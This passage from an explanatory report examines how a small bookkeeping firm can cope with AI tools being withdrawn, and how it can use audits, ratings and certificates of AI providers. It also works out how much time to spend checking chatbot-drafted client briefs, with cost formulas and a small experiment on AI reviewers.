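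OpenAI's stated reason for the withdrawal was that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market-research firm IDC, describes the decision as a competitive move, and OpenAI does sell a rival product, Codex. Both motives may be real. The programmers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor had no part in the dispute.

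They would keep the editor and their code, and IDC notes that they could still connect supported OpenAI models with their own API keys.

A diligent user could have partly foreseen this. The clause that let OpenAI cancel after a change of ownership was in a private contract, but the hostility between Musk and OpenAI was publicly known, and Fortune (2026) reported the purchase in June, noting that the companies had reached a tentative agreement in April. Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* dates the closing of the deal to August 14, two weeks before OpenAI's notice. A user who followed the news had nearly five months from June to try an alternative.

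The bookkeeper could face the same problem if her accounting software has a built-in assistant that runs on another company's model. She has no say in the contract between the two companies and may not know which model the assistant uses, so it is worth asking the vendor.

Insolvency could be worse than a dispute, because a company that runs out of money may be unable to keep its servers running through any notice period. Whoever takes over the business then decides what happens to it, and a customer who paid for a year in advance may have to claim the money back alongside other creditors. The risk is probably greater with a small vendor that repackages someone else's model than with the largest providers. Small private companies rarely publish enough about their finances for customers to judge that risk.

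### A rough estimate of the loss

A simple formula shows whether a fallback is worth paying for:

Expected yearly loss = f·d·L + p·M

Here f is the number of suspensions a year, d is the number of days each one lasts, L is the loss per day, p is the yearly chance that the tool disappears for good, and M is the cost of moving to another one.

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the length of the suspension, which matches that of Fable 5. Suppose a firm expects one 18-day suspension every three years (f = 1/3, d = 18) and loses $400 on each day of it. The firm also estimates a 25 percent chance each year that the tool is permanently withdrawn, in which case moving to another would cost $2,000. On average, suspensions cost the firm 1/3 × 18 × $400 = $2,400 a year and the withdrawal risk adds 0.25 × $2,000 = $500, for a total of $2,900.

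A fallback that halves this loss saves $1,450 a year. If a second chatbot costs $300 a year and staff spend ten hours a year at $50 an hour keeping in practice with it, the fallback costs $800 a year, for a net saving of $650.

The result depends heavily on L, which should count only what the firm still loses after switching to the next best option. During the Fable 5 suspension, a bookkeeper could have switched to Opus 4.8 within minutes, and her loss might have been $40 a day. The total then falls to $740, and a fallback saves $370, less than the $800 it costs. With the other numbers unchanged, the fallback breaks even at a loss of about $183 a day. Counting only the 12 weekdays of the suspension lowers the original total from $2,900 to $2,100.

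The average does not show how much the loss varies from year to year. In the example, a suspension costs $7,200 in the year it happens, and most years have none, so a firm with little cash might pay for a fallback that does not quite break even. The value of f is also close to a guess, because one long suspension in 2026 is weak evidence about the next ten years.

The formula suits version retirements poorly because they are nearly certain but cheap. Two a year at $150 each would add $300. It doesn't suit a quiet change in the tool's behaviour at all, because that causes extra errors in the briefs on days when the tool seems to be working.

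### Copies, second suppliers and fixed versions

The easiest protection is up to the user. If the bookkeeper keeps her prompts, the filings and the finished briefs in her own folder, she won't lose anything she can't replace if the provider withdraws the chatbot. Finding nine figures in three filings by hand might take her two hours, and she should do it occasionally so that she doesn't forget how.

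It is better for users to copy their work before they need the copies. According to OpenAI's release notes for October 2026, an organisation with a verified domain can require a user to move out of a personal ChatGPT workspace. The user then has seven days to export her chats, and the organisation's administrators cannot extend that period.

A firm can pay for a second supplier, but the second tool should run on a different company's model, because two products built on Fable 5 would have failed on the same evening. The firm can also write an exit plan. For a firm of twelve, this may be a single page that lists what work depends on the tool, where the copies are and who decides to switch. The firm can ask vendors about notice periods as part of its general vendor review.

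A firm with some technical help can use a fixed version through the API. OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 under a dated name, gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, so that software can keep calling the same version. This only postpones the move to another version. OpenAI scheduled the fixed August 2025 version of GPT-5 for removal in December 2026, about 16 months later.

Only providers can offer long notice and fixed versions, and both cost them money, because old models take up computers that could run new ones. Most users also would not want an unconditional promise to keep a model running for six months after someone finds a serious fault in it, so OpenAI's exception for safety and compliance is reasonable. But the exception means that notice periods give no protection in a case like that of Fable 5.

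A provider can at least make a change visible. Anthropic used an error message to tell developers that the model was gone and which one to use instead. An automatic switch to another model is more convenient, but a user who does not notice it may keep trusting prompts that she tested on the old model.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud and similar online services a right to switch providers. A provider can't require more than two months' notice. It must normally complete the transfer within 30 days, or within seven months if that is technically unfeasible. The customer must then have at least 30 more days to retrieve data. From January 12, 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching.

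The Act covers individuals as well as firms, and its definition of a data processing service probably includes many AI tools sold as online services. It excludes test versions and partly exempts services built for a single customer. A customer who leaves can take her inputs and outputs but not the provider's trade secrets, so she could keep her chats but not the model.

These rules help customers who want to leave a provider, but they do little for those whose provider withdraws a tool, because the Act does not require companies to keep a model on sale. The Act would not have kept Fable 5 running in June or GPT-5.5 in the ChatGPT menu in October. It gives no rights to customers outside the EU.

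DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, goes further for banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. Since January 2025 they have had to keep a register of their contracts for digital services. Where a service supports a critical or important function, they need a documented and tested exit plan, and the contract must provide for an adequate transition period. Contracts must also ensure that the company can recover its data if the supplier becomes insolvent or shuts down. These duties fall mainly on the financial company, which has to get its supplier to agree to the terms.

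A bank that used a chatbot to assess credit would probably need such a plan, but the bookkeeper's firm would not, even if it did similar work for a client, because DORA does not cover bookkeepers. Lawmakers left out audit firms too, though they asked the European Commission to consider by January 2026 whether to include them. Most small insurance brokers are also exempt. A twelve-person bookkeeping firm in the EU has a right to take its data elsewhere, but it has to plan on its own initiative for a sudden loss of the tool.

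## Ratings, audits and certificates in place of the user's own assessment

The 352-draft test would take the bookkeeper nearly seven years, but an outside assessor with a small team might finish it in a few weeks. The test takes 176 hours of checking, or about one minute per user if 10,000 users rely on the result. If each of them ran the test alone, it would take them 1.76 million hours in total.

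Outside checks include ratings, which grade companies or products on a scale, and audits, which examine whether a company meets stated requirements. They also include certificates, which are assessors' statements that a company or product meets a standard and are usually valid for a fixed period.

### How one check can serve many users

Suppose an assessor offered a certificate for chatbots that summarise company filings. The bookkeeper could rely on it only if five conditions were met.

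Somebody first has to write a standard precise enough to measure. "Gives accurate financial information" is too vague, because two assessors could test the same chatbot and disagree. They could instead measure whether it "gets at most 1 percent of figures wrong, on filings published after the model's training ended". However, a provider can tune its tool to a precise test, and the standard doesn't cover tasks the test omits, such as working out which of three companies has the most debt for its size.

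The assessor then needs access. An ordinary subscription may be enough to count wrong figures, but finding out what happens to uploaded invoices requires looking inside the company. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI audits, describes a booking program that American Airlines supplied to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the program always listed American's own flights first, even if they were longer or more expensive. A travel agent who saw only the list had little chance of noticing this bias.

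Assessors usually need the company's consent to examine its model, and the company often pays their fee. An assessor who fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient rival.

A published finding applies to the version the assessor tested. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 after ten weeks. If testing had taken eight of those weeks, the finding would have described the latest model for only two.

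Someone also has to enforce the standard by withdrawing the certificate, fining the company or taking it to court. Otherwise a company that fails can keep quiet about the result.

Finally, the user has to interpret a short signal, such as a grade or a badge. Under the 1 percent standard, a brief with nine figures would contain at least one error about 8.6 percent of the time, if errors occur independently. A bookkeeper who reads the badge as "99 percent accurate" might expect one faulty brief in a hundred instead of about one in twelve.

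### What the AI Safety Index grades

The index that put Anthropic first for safety practices is a rating of companies. The Future of Life Institute used 37 indicators in six domains for its Summer 2026 edition. The overall results, with the grades in two of the domains, were:

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
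| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Existential safety covers preparations for future AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities and escape control. The other four domains are risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

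The institute collected system cards, research papers, company policies, news reports and scores on safety benchmarks. It also sent 35 questions to each of the nine companies, and five answered. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the domains in their own fields and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across the six domains.

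Letter grades make some small differences look large. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition and missed it this time by 0.02 points. One expert grading OpenAI a full letter higher in a single domain would have been roughly enough to keep the C+. xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points. But the gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too wide to depend on one expert's opinion.

The evidence comes mostly from what companies chose to publish, as with the Transparency Index. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A few indicators also reflect the institute's own aims. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, one records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another records whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A reader who disagrees with that call would want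 to discount the grade a little.

The domain most relevant to the bookkeeper is current harms. Its single grade combines indicators on user privacy, which bears on the invoice list, with others on military use and watermarks that identify AI-made content. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud score higher than Meta in this domain, although Meta ranks above both overall.

None of the 37 indicators measures how often a model misreads a filing, which helps explain why the index and the test scores on company filings rank the providers differently. The grades also apply to whole companies, not to particular models or tasks. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5. The gap matters less for a governance grade than it would for an error rate, because governance changes slowly.

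### Illinois requires audits of the largest developers

Laws in California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks. Akerman, a US law firm, calls such transparency rules "buyer beware", because the public has to judge what the companies publish. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), notes that neither law requires an independent audit of compliance.

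Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The requirement covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, including whether it has followed its own framework. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the company secures unreleased models, but the company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A company with a lenient framework could therefore pass more easily than one that sometimes breaks its own strict rules.

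The rules on access are stronger. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read the material on its premises. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

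The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The Act gives users no right to sue over a violation.

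It also does not concern wrong figures in a client brief. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A wrong debt figure would fall far short of this definition even if it destroyed a client's whole business.

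### California starts with the auditors

California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The Office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary, and the law does not require any company to hire an IVO.

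An IVO could in principle examine everyday reliability, because the law does not limit "risks" to catastrophes. Applicants must propose the benchmarks and methods they would use, so one could propose a test on company filings, but a provider would then have to volunteer for it.

An earlier version of the bill would have come closer to what the bookkeeper needs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it in July as having a state commission write two levels of standards for AI systems, both covering efficacy and reliability as well as safety and security. The final law drops the commission and both levels of standards. The agency will instead set criteria for assessors and consider existing standards, so it is still undecided what a chatbot would have to do to pass.

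The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), unregistered auditors will then be unable to sell or conduct the audits the law covers. SB 813 describes such audits as checks on the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register.

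Under AB 1405, an auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it or have a financial relationship likely to impair the auditor's independence. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final law may still deter obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor could start discussing a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

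A register of auditors could help a firm avoid a fake auditor, but it would not help the firm choose a chatbot, because a registered auditor may have examined only the provider's procedures or may never have examined that provider.

### Voluntary promises and a management standard

In September 2026, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

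- technical controls on the model, including monitoring for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord specifies no common auditor or test method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves, so two companies could each claim to have passed an audit after quite different tests.

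Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within an AI company. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to bringing them in and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same. The value of these pledges will depend on what the evaluators can see and publish. In June, Anthropic had proposed rules for independent evaluators as part of a possible law. The committee's analysis quotes the proposal, under which evaluators would receive unredacted risk reports, test the company's most capable models and publish a review with any disagreements. Neither company has to follow that proposal to keep its September pledge.

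An evaluator embedded in a company could examine a model before its release, whereas an annual auditor might arrive after the company has replaced it. But evaluators who work alongside the company's staff every day may start to see its problems the way the staff do.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct problems. Independent certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates, which typically last three years with yearly follow-up audits. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received one. The standard also covers organisations that only use AI, so the bookkeeper's firm could apply, but a certificate would probably cost a firm of twelve more than it was worth.

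Such a certificate is evidence that a company has a procedure for handling errors. It sets no maximum error rate for a chatbot, so a company with excellent procedures can still sell a model that often gets figures wrong. A firm should read the scope statement before relying on a vendor's certificate, because the certificate may cover one product or department and not the tool the firm wants to buy.

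| Scheme | Frontier dangers | Company process | Everyday reliability | Who must take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Yes | Yes | Barely, through some safety benchmarks | Nobody, but the institute grades companies anyway |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes, for those dangers | No | Large frontier developers from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Possible | Possible | Possible, if a provider volunteers | Nobody |
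| California AB 1405 | Only through the audits it covers | Yes, in those audits | No | Auditors from 2029 |
| White House accord | Yes | Yes | No | Companies that signed |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Probably | No sign of it so far | Companies that pledged |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only as part of general risk management | Yes | Only procedures for managing it | Organisations that want a certificate |

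The EU's conformity duties for high-risk AI systems are a separate matter, but they would hardly cover an ordinary client brief either.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat and a privacy seal online

Other industries have tried outside checks for longer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that the auditors, whom the factories chose and paid, systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher.

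The researchers then tested a different arrangement for two years. They assigned auditors at random to one group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had independent teams repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report an excessive reading as compliant. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution.

This is unusually good evidence that outside checks can work, because the researchers randomly assigned factories to the two arrangements. The same standard applied to both groups, but the arrangements differed in who selected and paid the auditors and whether anyone checked the auditors' work. Because the researchers changed several rules at once, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

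Illinois and California have adopted only part of this remedy. Both forbid fees that depend on the result, but they let the company pay its assessor directly and don't assign assessors at random. In its June proposal, Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would be closer to the central fund in Gujarat.

The comparison also favours testing for everyday errors over auditing safety plans. A second team can repeat a measurement of chimney smoke or a comparison of a chatbot's figures with a filing. It is much harder to recheck whether a company's plan for catastrophic risks is adequate, because experts may disagree even when they have all the documents.

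The failure of TRUSTe's privacy seal is closer to the bookkeeper's situation. Websites displayed the seal to show visitors that they handled personal data responsibly. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) compared sites with and without the seal, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

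The likely explanation is that TRUSTe did not check applicants strictly enough, and a dubious site had more to gain from a seal than a well-known one that visitors already trusted. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly review in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe settled the case. Visitors who saw the seal had no way to know whether a site's review was out of date.

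A voluntary badge for AI tools could attract the wrong applicants, because a little-known vendor that repackages another company's model needs a badge more than OpenAI does. If the test is easy, the badge might be a slight warning sign. A test that weak tools usually fail would avoid this, because the vendors with the most to gain from the badge could not get it.

### Cost, incumbents and false assurance

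Critics object that audits cost too much and that there are too few people to do them. The state agency responsible for California's register estimated that running it would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), which analysed an earlier version of the bill. That would be about 13 to 26 cents per Californian, not including the cost of the audits themselves. The law lets the agency recover money through registration fees, which auditors will probably pass on to their clients.

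Testing the tools would be a separate expense. Checking 352 briefs for each of five model versions a year takes 880 hours, or $88,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Covering 50 kinds of office work would raise this to $4.4 million a year for one provider. A large provider could afford that, and the amount is small compared with the value of the hours users would otherwise spend. A small vendor probably couldn't, but it could limit its tests to the one or two tasks it advertises.

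The shortage of auditors is a stronger objection. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the Assembly committee quotes. They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, clear standards and legal accountability before anyone relied on their reports. California's two laws partly address this. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", with the Californian laws laying the groundwork for later requirements. It makes sense to establish who is qualified before making audits compulsory, but this does little for users in the meantime.

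A related worry is that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, the signatories of the White House accord will develop their own standards, and SB 813 requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies. Established companies can also afford the fixed cost of an audit more easily than new ones.

The Illinois law largely avoids this last problem, since companies with revenue of $500 million or less are exempt from the audit. The support of large companies is also weak evidence of capture, because a company might support a good rule too. Writing standards requires people who know how the models work, and many of them work for these companies. SB 813 requires AI safety experts in the same working groups. That is a reasonable precaution, but it would be better if someone without a stake in the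 result also chose and paid the assessors, as in Gujarat.

False assurance is the most serious objection for ordinary users. A bookkeeper who sees an "audited" label may stop opening the filings, even if the auditor looked only at safeguards against biological weapons. She could then send out more wrong figures than she would have without the audit. California's agency must publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but few users will visit the agency's website to read it. SB 813 is more useful in court, where an audit under one of its standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

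A more informative label would reduce the risk. It could give the model version, the task, the date and the result, for example "a wrong figure in 9 of 100 test briefs, March 2027". The bookkeeper could then see whether the test covered her kind of work and how often it found mistakes. She still wouldn't know which of her own briefs contained mistakes. A low error rate might justify checking fewer figures, but how many fewer depends on how long the check takes and what a mistake would cost her client.

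## How much checking of the output is worth doing

Even if a trustworthy label gave the chatbot's error rate as one brief in ten, the bookkeeper would still have to decide how long to spend checking each draft. An hour of checking could use up the time the chatbot saved, but if she skipped the check, one client brief in ten would contain an error. Lijo works out the best amount of checking time in the same preprint that reports the 352-draft test.

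### Checking as a search

The calculation uses search theory, which Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. If someone looks steadily for an object with no idea where it is, the chance that she has not yet found it falls exponentially. For a draft with one error in it, the chance of finding the error within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 5 minutes, she has a 63 percent chance of finding the error within five minutes and an 86 percent chance within ten.

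Let q be the chance that a draft contains an error. An error she finds costs R minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs somebody c minutes later on. The expected cost of a draft is then

V + q·s(V)·R + q·(1 − s(V))·c.

The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q/κ, and each error found saves c − R minutes. Checking therefore pays only if q(c − R)/κ is greater than 1, which means that q has to be above the threshold

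q† = κ/(c − R).

Each further minute is worth less, because she is more likely to have found the error already. She should stop when another minute of checking would save only a minute. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives the best checking time:

V* = κ ln(q/q†).

The chance that an error remains in the draft at that point is q·e^(−V*/κ), which equals the threshold q†. So if the drafts' error rate was above the threshold, however far above, the share of briefs that go out wrong equals the threshold.

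### The bookkeeper's twelve minutes

Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped error costs ten hours. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. With one draft in ten wrong, the bookkeeper should check for 5 × ln(0.10/0.0085), or about 12.3 minutes. The formula gives these results for other error rates:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Briefs that go out wrong | Expected total cost per brief |
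|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 25.8 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 18.3 min |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 0.85% | 11.6 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 5.9 min |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 3.0 min |

The total includes time spent on checking and repairs, and time lost later to errors that weren't caught. If she didn't check at all, she would lose an average of 60 minutes per brief at a 10 percent error rate.

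A tool that errs on 1 percent of drafts instead of 30 percent saves her 17 minutes of checking, but surprisingly, her clients get just as many wrong briefs (third column) because she checks less. They get fewer only once the tool is so accurate that checking is no longer worth her time.

Suppose the chatbot makes its drafts easier to check by putting a page number beside each figure, and this halves κ to 2.5 minutes. At a 10 percent error rate, the best checking time falls to 7.9 minutes and the share of wrong briefs falls to 0.42 percent. But if the drafts are already quite good, with an error rate below about 2.3 percent in this example, making them slightly easier to check increases the best checking time. The total cost still falls.

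The third column is flat because of the exponential formula. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the escape rate changed with the tool's accuracy. It also changes if she stops at the first error instead of finishing her planned time. In that case 0.60 percent of briefs go out wrong at a 30 percent error rate and 0.84 percent at a 2 percent error rate, so slightly more errors escape with the better tool. It is safer to conclude that a better tool may not reduce escaped errors much than to expect a rate of exactly 0.85 percent.

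### The cost of over-trust

If the bookkeeper believes the error rate is 1 percent when it is 10 percent, she checks for less than a minute and about 8.5 percent of her briefs go out wrong. She measures a saving of about 12 minutes per brief, but the extra errors she misses cause a loss of about 46 minutes, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes per brief.

For someone who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m and still does some checking, the expected loss is

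κ(m − 1 − ln m).

With κ = 5 and m = 10, the formula gives the 33.5 minutes. It also covers the opposite mistake, where m is below 1. If she overestimates the error rate tenfold (m = 0.1), she loses only 7 minutes per brief, because she checks for about 11.5 minutes longer than she should but saves about 4.5 minutes by catching more errors.

A user who does not know q should use the average of the rates she considers possible, because the expected loss is the time spent checking plus a term proportional to q. If 1 percent and 10 percent seem equally likely to her, she should check as if the rate were 5.5 percent, which means about nine minutes. That is much closer to the right time for a 10 percent rate than for a 1 percent rate.

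*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In its model, a worker divides limited effort among projects and takes on more of them as the AI seems to improve. If she overrates the AI, she can withdraw so much effort from each project that a more capable AI lowers the total result. If she underrates it, better AI still helps, but more slowly. It is somewhat reassuring that both results suggest caution is the less harmful mistake, though neither comes from observing people at work.

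### When someone else pays

So far, c has been the full cost of an escaped error. The bookkeeper may bear only part of it. A client who stops selling to a sound customer because of a wrong debt figure loses the business, while she loses perhaps an hour to an awkward phone call and a corrected brief. If she considers only her own cost, the formula gives these results at a 10 percent error rate:

| Cost to her of an escaped error | Her checking time | Briefs that go out wrong | Total cost to everyone |
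|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 min (she fears for her job) | 23.9 min | 0.08% | 25.4 min |
| 600 min (the full cost) | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 18.3 min |
| 300 min | 8.8 min | 1.7% | 20.0 min |
| 120 min | 3.9 min | 4.5% | 31.8 min |
| 60 min | none | 10% | 60.0 min |

She does nearly the right amount of checking if she bears half the cost, but none if she bears a tenth. In the last row, she is neither lazy nor mistaken about the tool, and telling her that chatbots make errors would not change her decision.

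*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds this conflict into a broader model. The worker also decides whether to use the AI, and the institution that employs her gains and loses different amounts from the result than she does. A worker who is poor at spotting AI errors may still delegate the task to save effort, although the institution would be better off if she did it herself. More accurate AI can lead more such workers to delegate, so the quality of their work can fall as the tool improves. Lijo's result doesn't cover this effect because it assumes that the worker uses the tool.

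In Huang and colleagues' model, small differences in ability can also move a worker abruptly from doing a task by hand to delegating it to AI without checking the output. They illustrate how to fit the model to data with one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician fully matched the experts in 44.7 percent of cases when working alone and in 39.5 percent when using AI, and took about a third less time with AI. The difference in matches is only two cases, which is too small to show that AI affected accuracy.

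*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that correcting the incentive by paying for accurate work becomes ever more expensive as AI improves, if pay depends only on observed accuracy. With a tool that is right 99 percent of the time, a bookkeeper who never checks will earn nearly every bonus anyway. An employer who can observe the checking could reward it directly. In Huang and colleagues' model, such rewards lead more workers to check what they delegate, and AI lowers the quality of their work less often, though the effect depends on the worker's ability.

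Penalties can also make checking worthwhile. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking AI-drafted briefs because sanctions and malpractice claims make an unchecked error more expensive than the check. A bookkeeper rarely faces such penalties for an unchecked client brief. Unchecked work is also likely to grow if, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, the cost of automating a task is falling faster than the cost of verifying the result.

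### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model in 540 sessions with AI agents and no human participants. In the main experiments, the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and its task resembled the bookkeeper's. It received a draft brief with nine figures on three companies, taken from filings published after the AI models' training data were collected. Some drafts contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up figures one at a time and was told to count each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and a missed error as a loss of ten hours.

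When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but it almost always looked up all nine figures or none. At an error rate of 2 percent, it looked up none in three-quarters of reviews, and at 10 percent or more it looked up all nine every time. The switch came near 4.5 percent, where the 27 minutes needed for a full check equal the expected loss from skipping it.

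Lijo then told the AI reviewer that the error rate was 3 percent when it was really 30 percent. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out wrong. When the reviewer had the true rate, no briefs went out wrong. Over-trust saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors that the reviewer missed. Adding an instruction to treat the stated track record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3 percent figure unverified but still checked nothing.

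This confirms the direction of the effect for one AI model that had the costs in its instructions. The size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of 3 percent, which is below the break-even point. If Lijo had told the reviewer that the error rate was 10 percent, it would probably have checked everything and missed nothing. The experiment also couldn't test whether better tools leave the escape rate unchanged, because no errors escaped when the reviewer knew that the error rate was 10 percent or more.

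There are other reasons for caution. The preprint has a single author, an independent researcher who works on AI software, and shows no sign of peer review. Claude helped write the analysis code and the text, and Claude models served as both drafters and reviewers. The formulas assume that a draft has at most one error that matters, that the checker never raises a false alarm, and that she knows q. A real brief could have three wrong figures, and finding one would be a good reason to look harder for the others.

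The bookkeeper can also finish her search, which the formula doesn't allow for. If comparing all nine figures takes half an hour and finds every wrong one, the full comparison is worth doing at error rates above 30/590, or about 5.1 percent. At 10 percent, it takes 31 minutes in total, including repairs. That is more than the 18.3 minutes in the first table, because κ = 5 assumes she spots errors faster than a line-by-line comparison would, but still far less than the 60 minutes she would lose by skipping the check.

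Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, gives a similar all-or-nothing rule for readers of scientific papers. A reader should ignore a paper that is unlikely to be right, trust one whose expected damage is too small to justify the effort of checking it, and verify those in between. Kuhle adds that readers have limited attention, so as AI makes papers easier to write and their number grows, readers verify a smaller share. A bookkeeper who drafts ten briefs a day instead of three would need five hours for full comparisons instead of an hour and a half.

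### Outputs that are cheap or expensive to check

There is evidence that the effort of checking affects how much people rely on AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that participants accepted fewer wrong AI answers when a bonus raised the stakes. On hard tasks, explanations also reduced over-reliance, but participants used explanations less when they were difficult to understand.

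*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps a person check the answer. It lists 29 results from earlier experiments. The explanation made checking possible in only five of them, and these were the only ones where it clearly helped people and AI together do better than either alone. Most of the other explanations described how the AI had reached its answer, for example by highlighting influential words. Such an explanation can be plausible even when the answer is wrong.

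The main example is a maze. If an AI says there is a way through and draws the path, a person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. But if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit is not enough to check the answer. The same is true of the bookkeeper's brief. A page number lets her check one company's debt, but to confirm which company has the most debt for its size, she needs the figures for all three.

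Her outputs differ widely in how much work they take to check:

| Output | How to check it | Likely effort |
|---|---|---|
| A sum or growth rate | Recalculate it in a spreadsheet | Under a minute |
| A figure with a page number | Open the filing at that page | A minute or two |
| A citation | Find the source, then read whether it supports the claim | A minute to find it, longer to read it |
| A missing fact | Search the filings for anything the draft should mention | Possibly hours |
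| A judgement about whether a customer will pay | Ask an expert, or wait and see | High, with no certain answer |

Omissions are hard to find because there is nothing on the page to look up. If finding one takes an hour on average (κ = 60), the threshold rises to 10.2 percent. Even if one brief in ten leaves out something important, searching for omissions takes more time than it saves, although each undetected omission still results in ten lost hours. The bookkeeper can lower κ by writing a short list of things to look for before she reads the draft, such as restated revenue, a changed financial year or a new loan.

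AI is of limited help in finding omissions so far. *One note in three* (2026), on AI-written medical notes, reports a method that lists the facts in the conversation and then looks for each one in the note. It caught 36.9 percent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the clean ones. But people do not necessarily find omissions harder to catch than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors caught omissions and other errors at similarly low rates.

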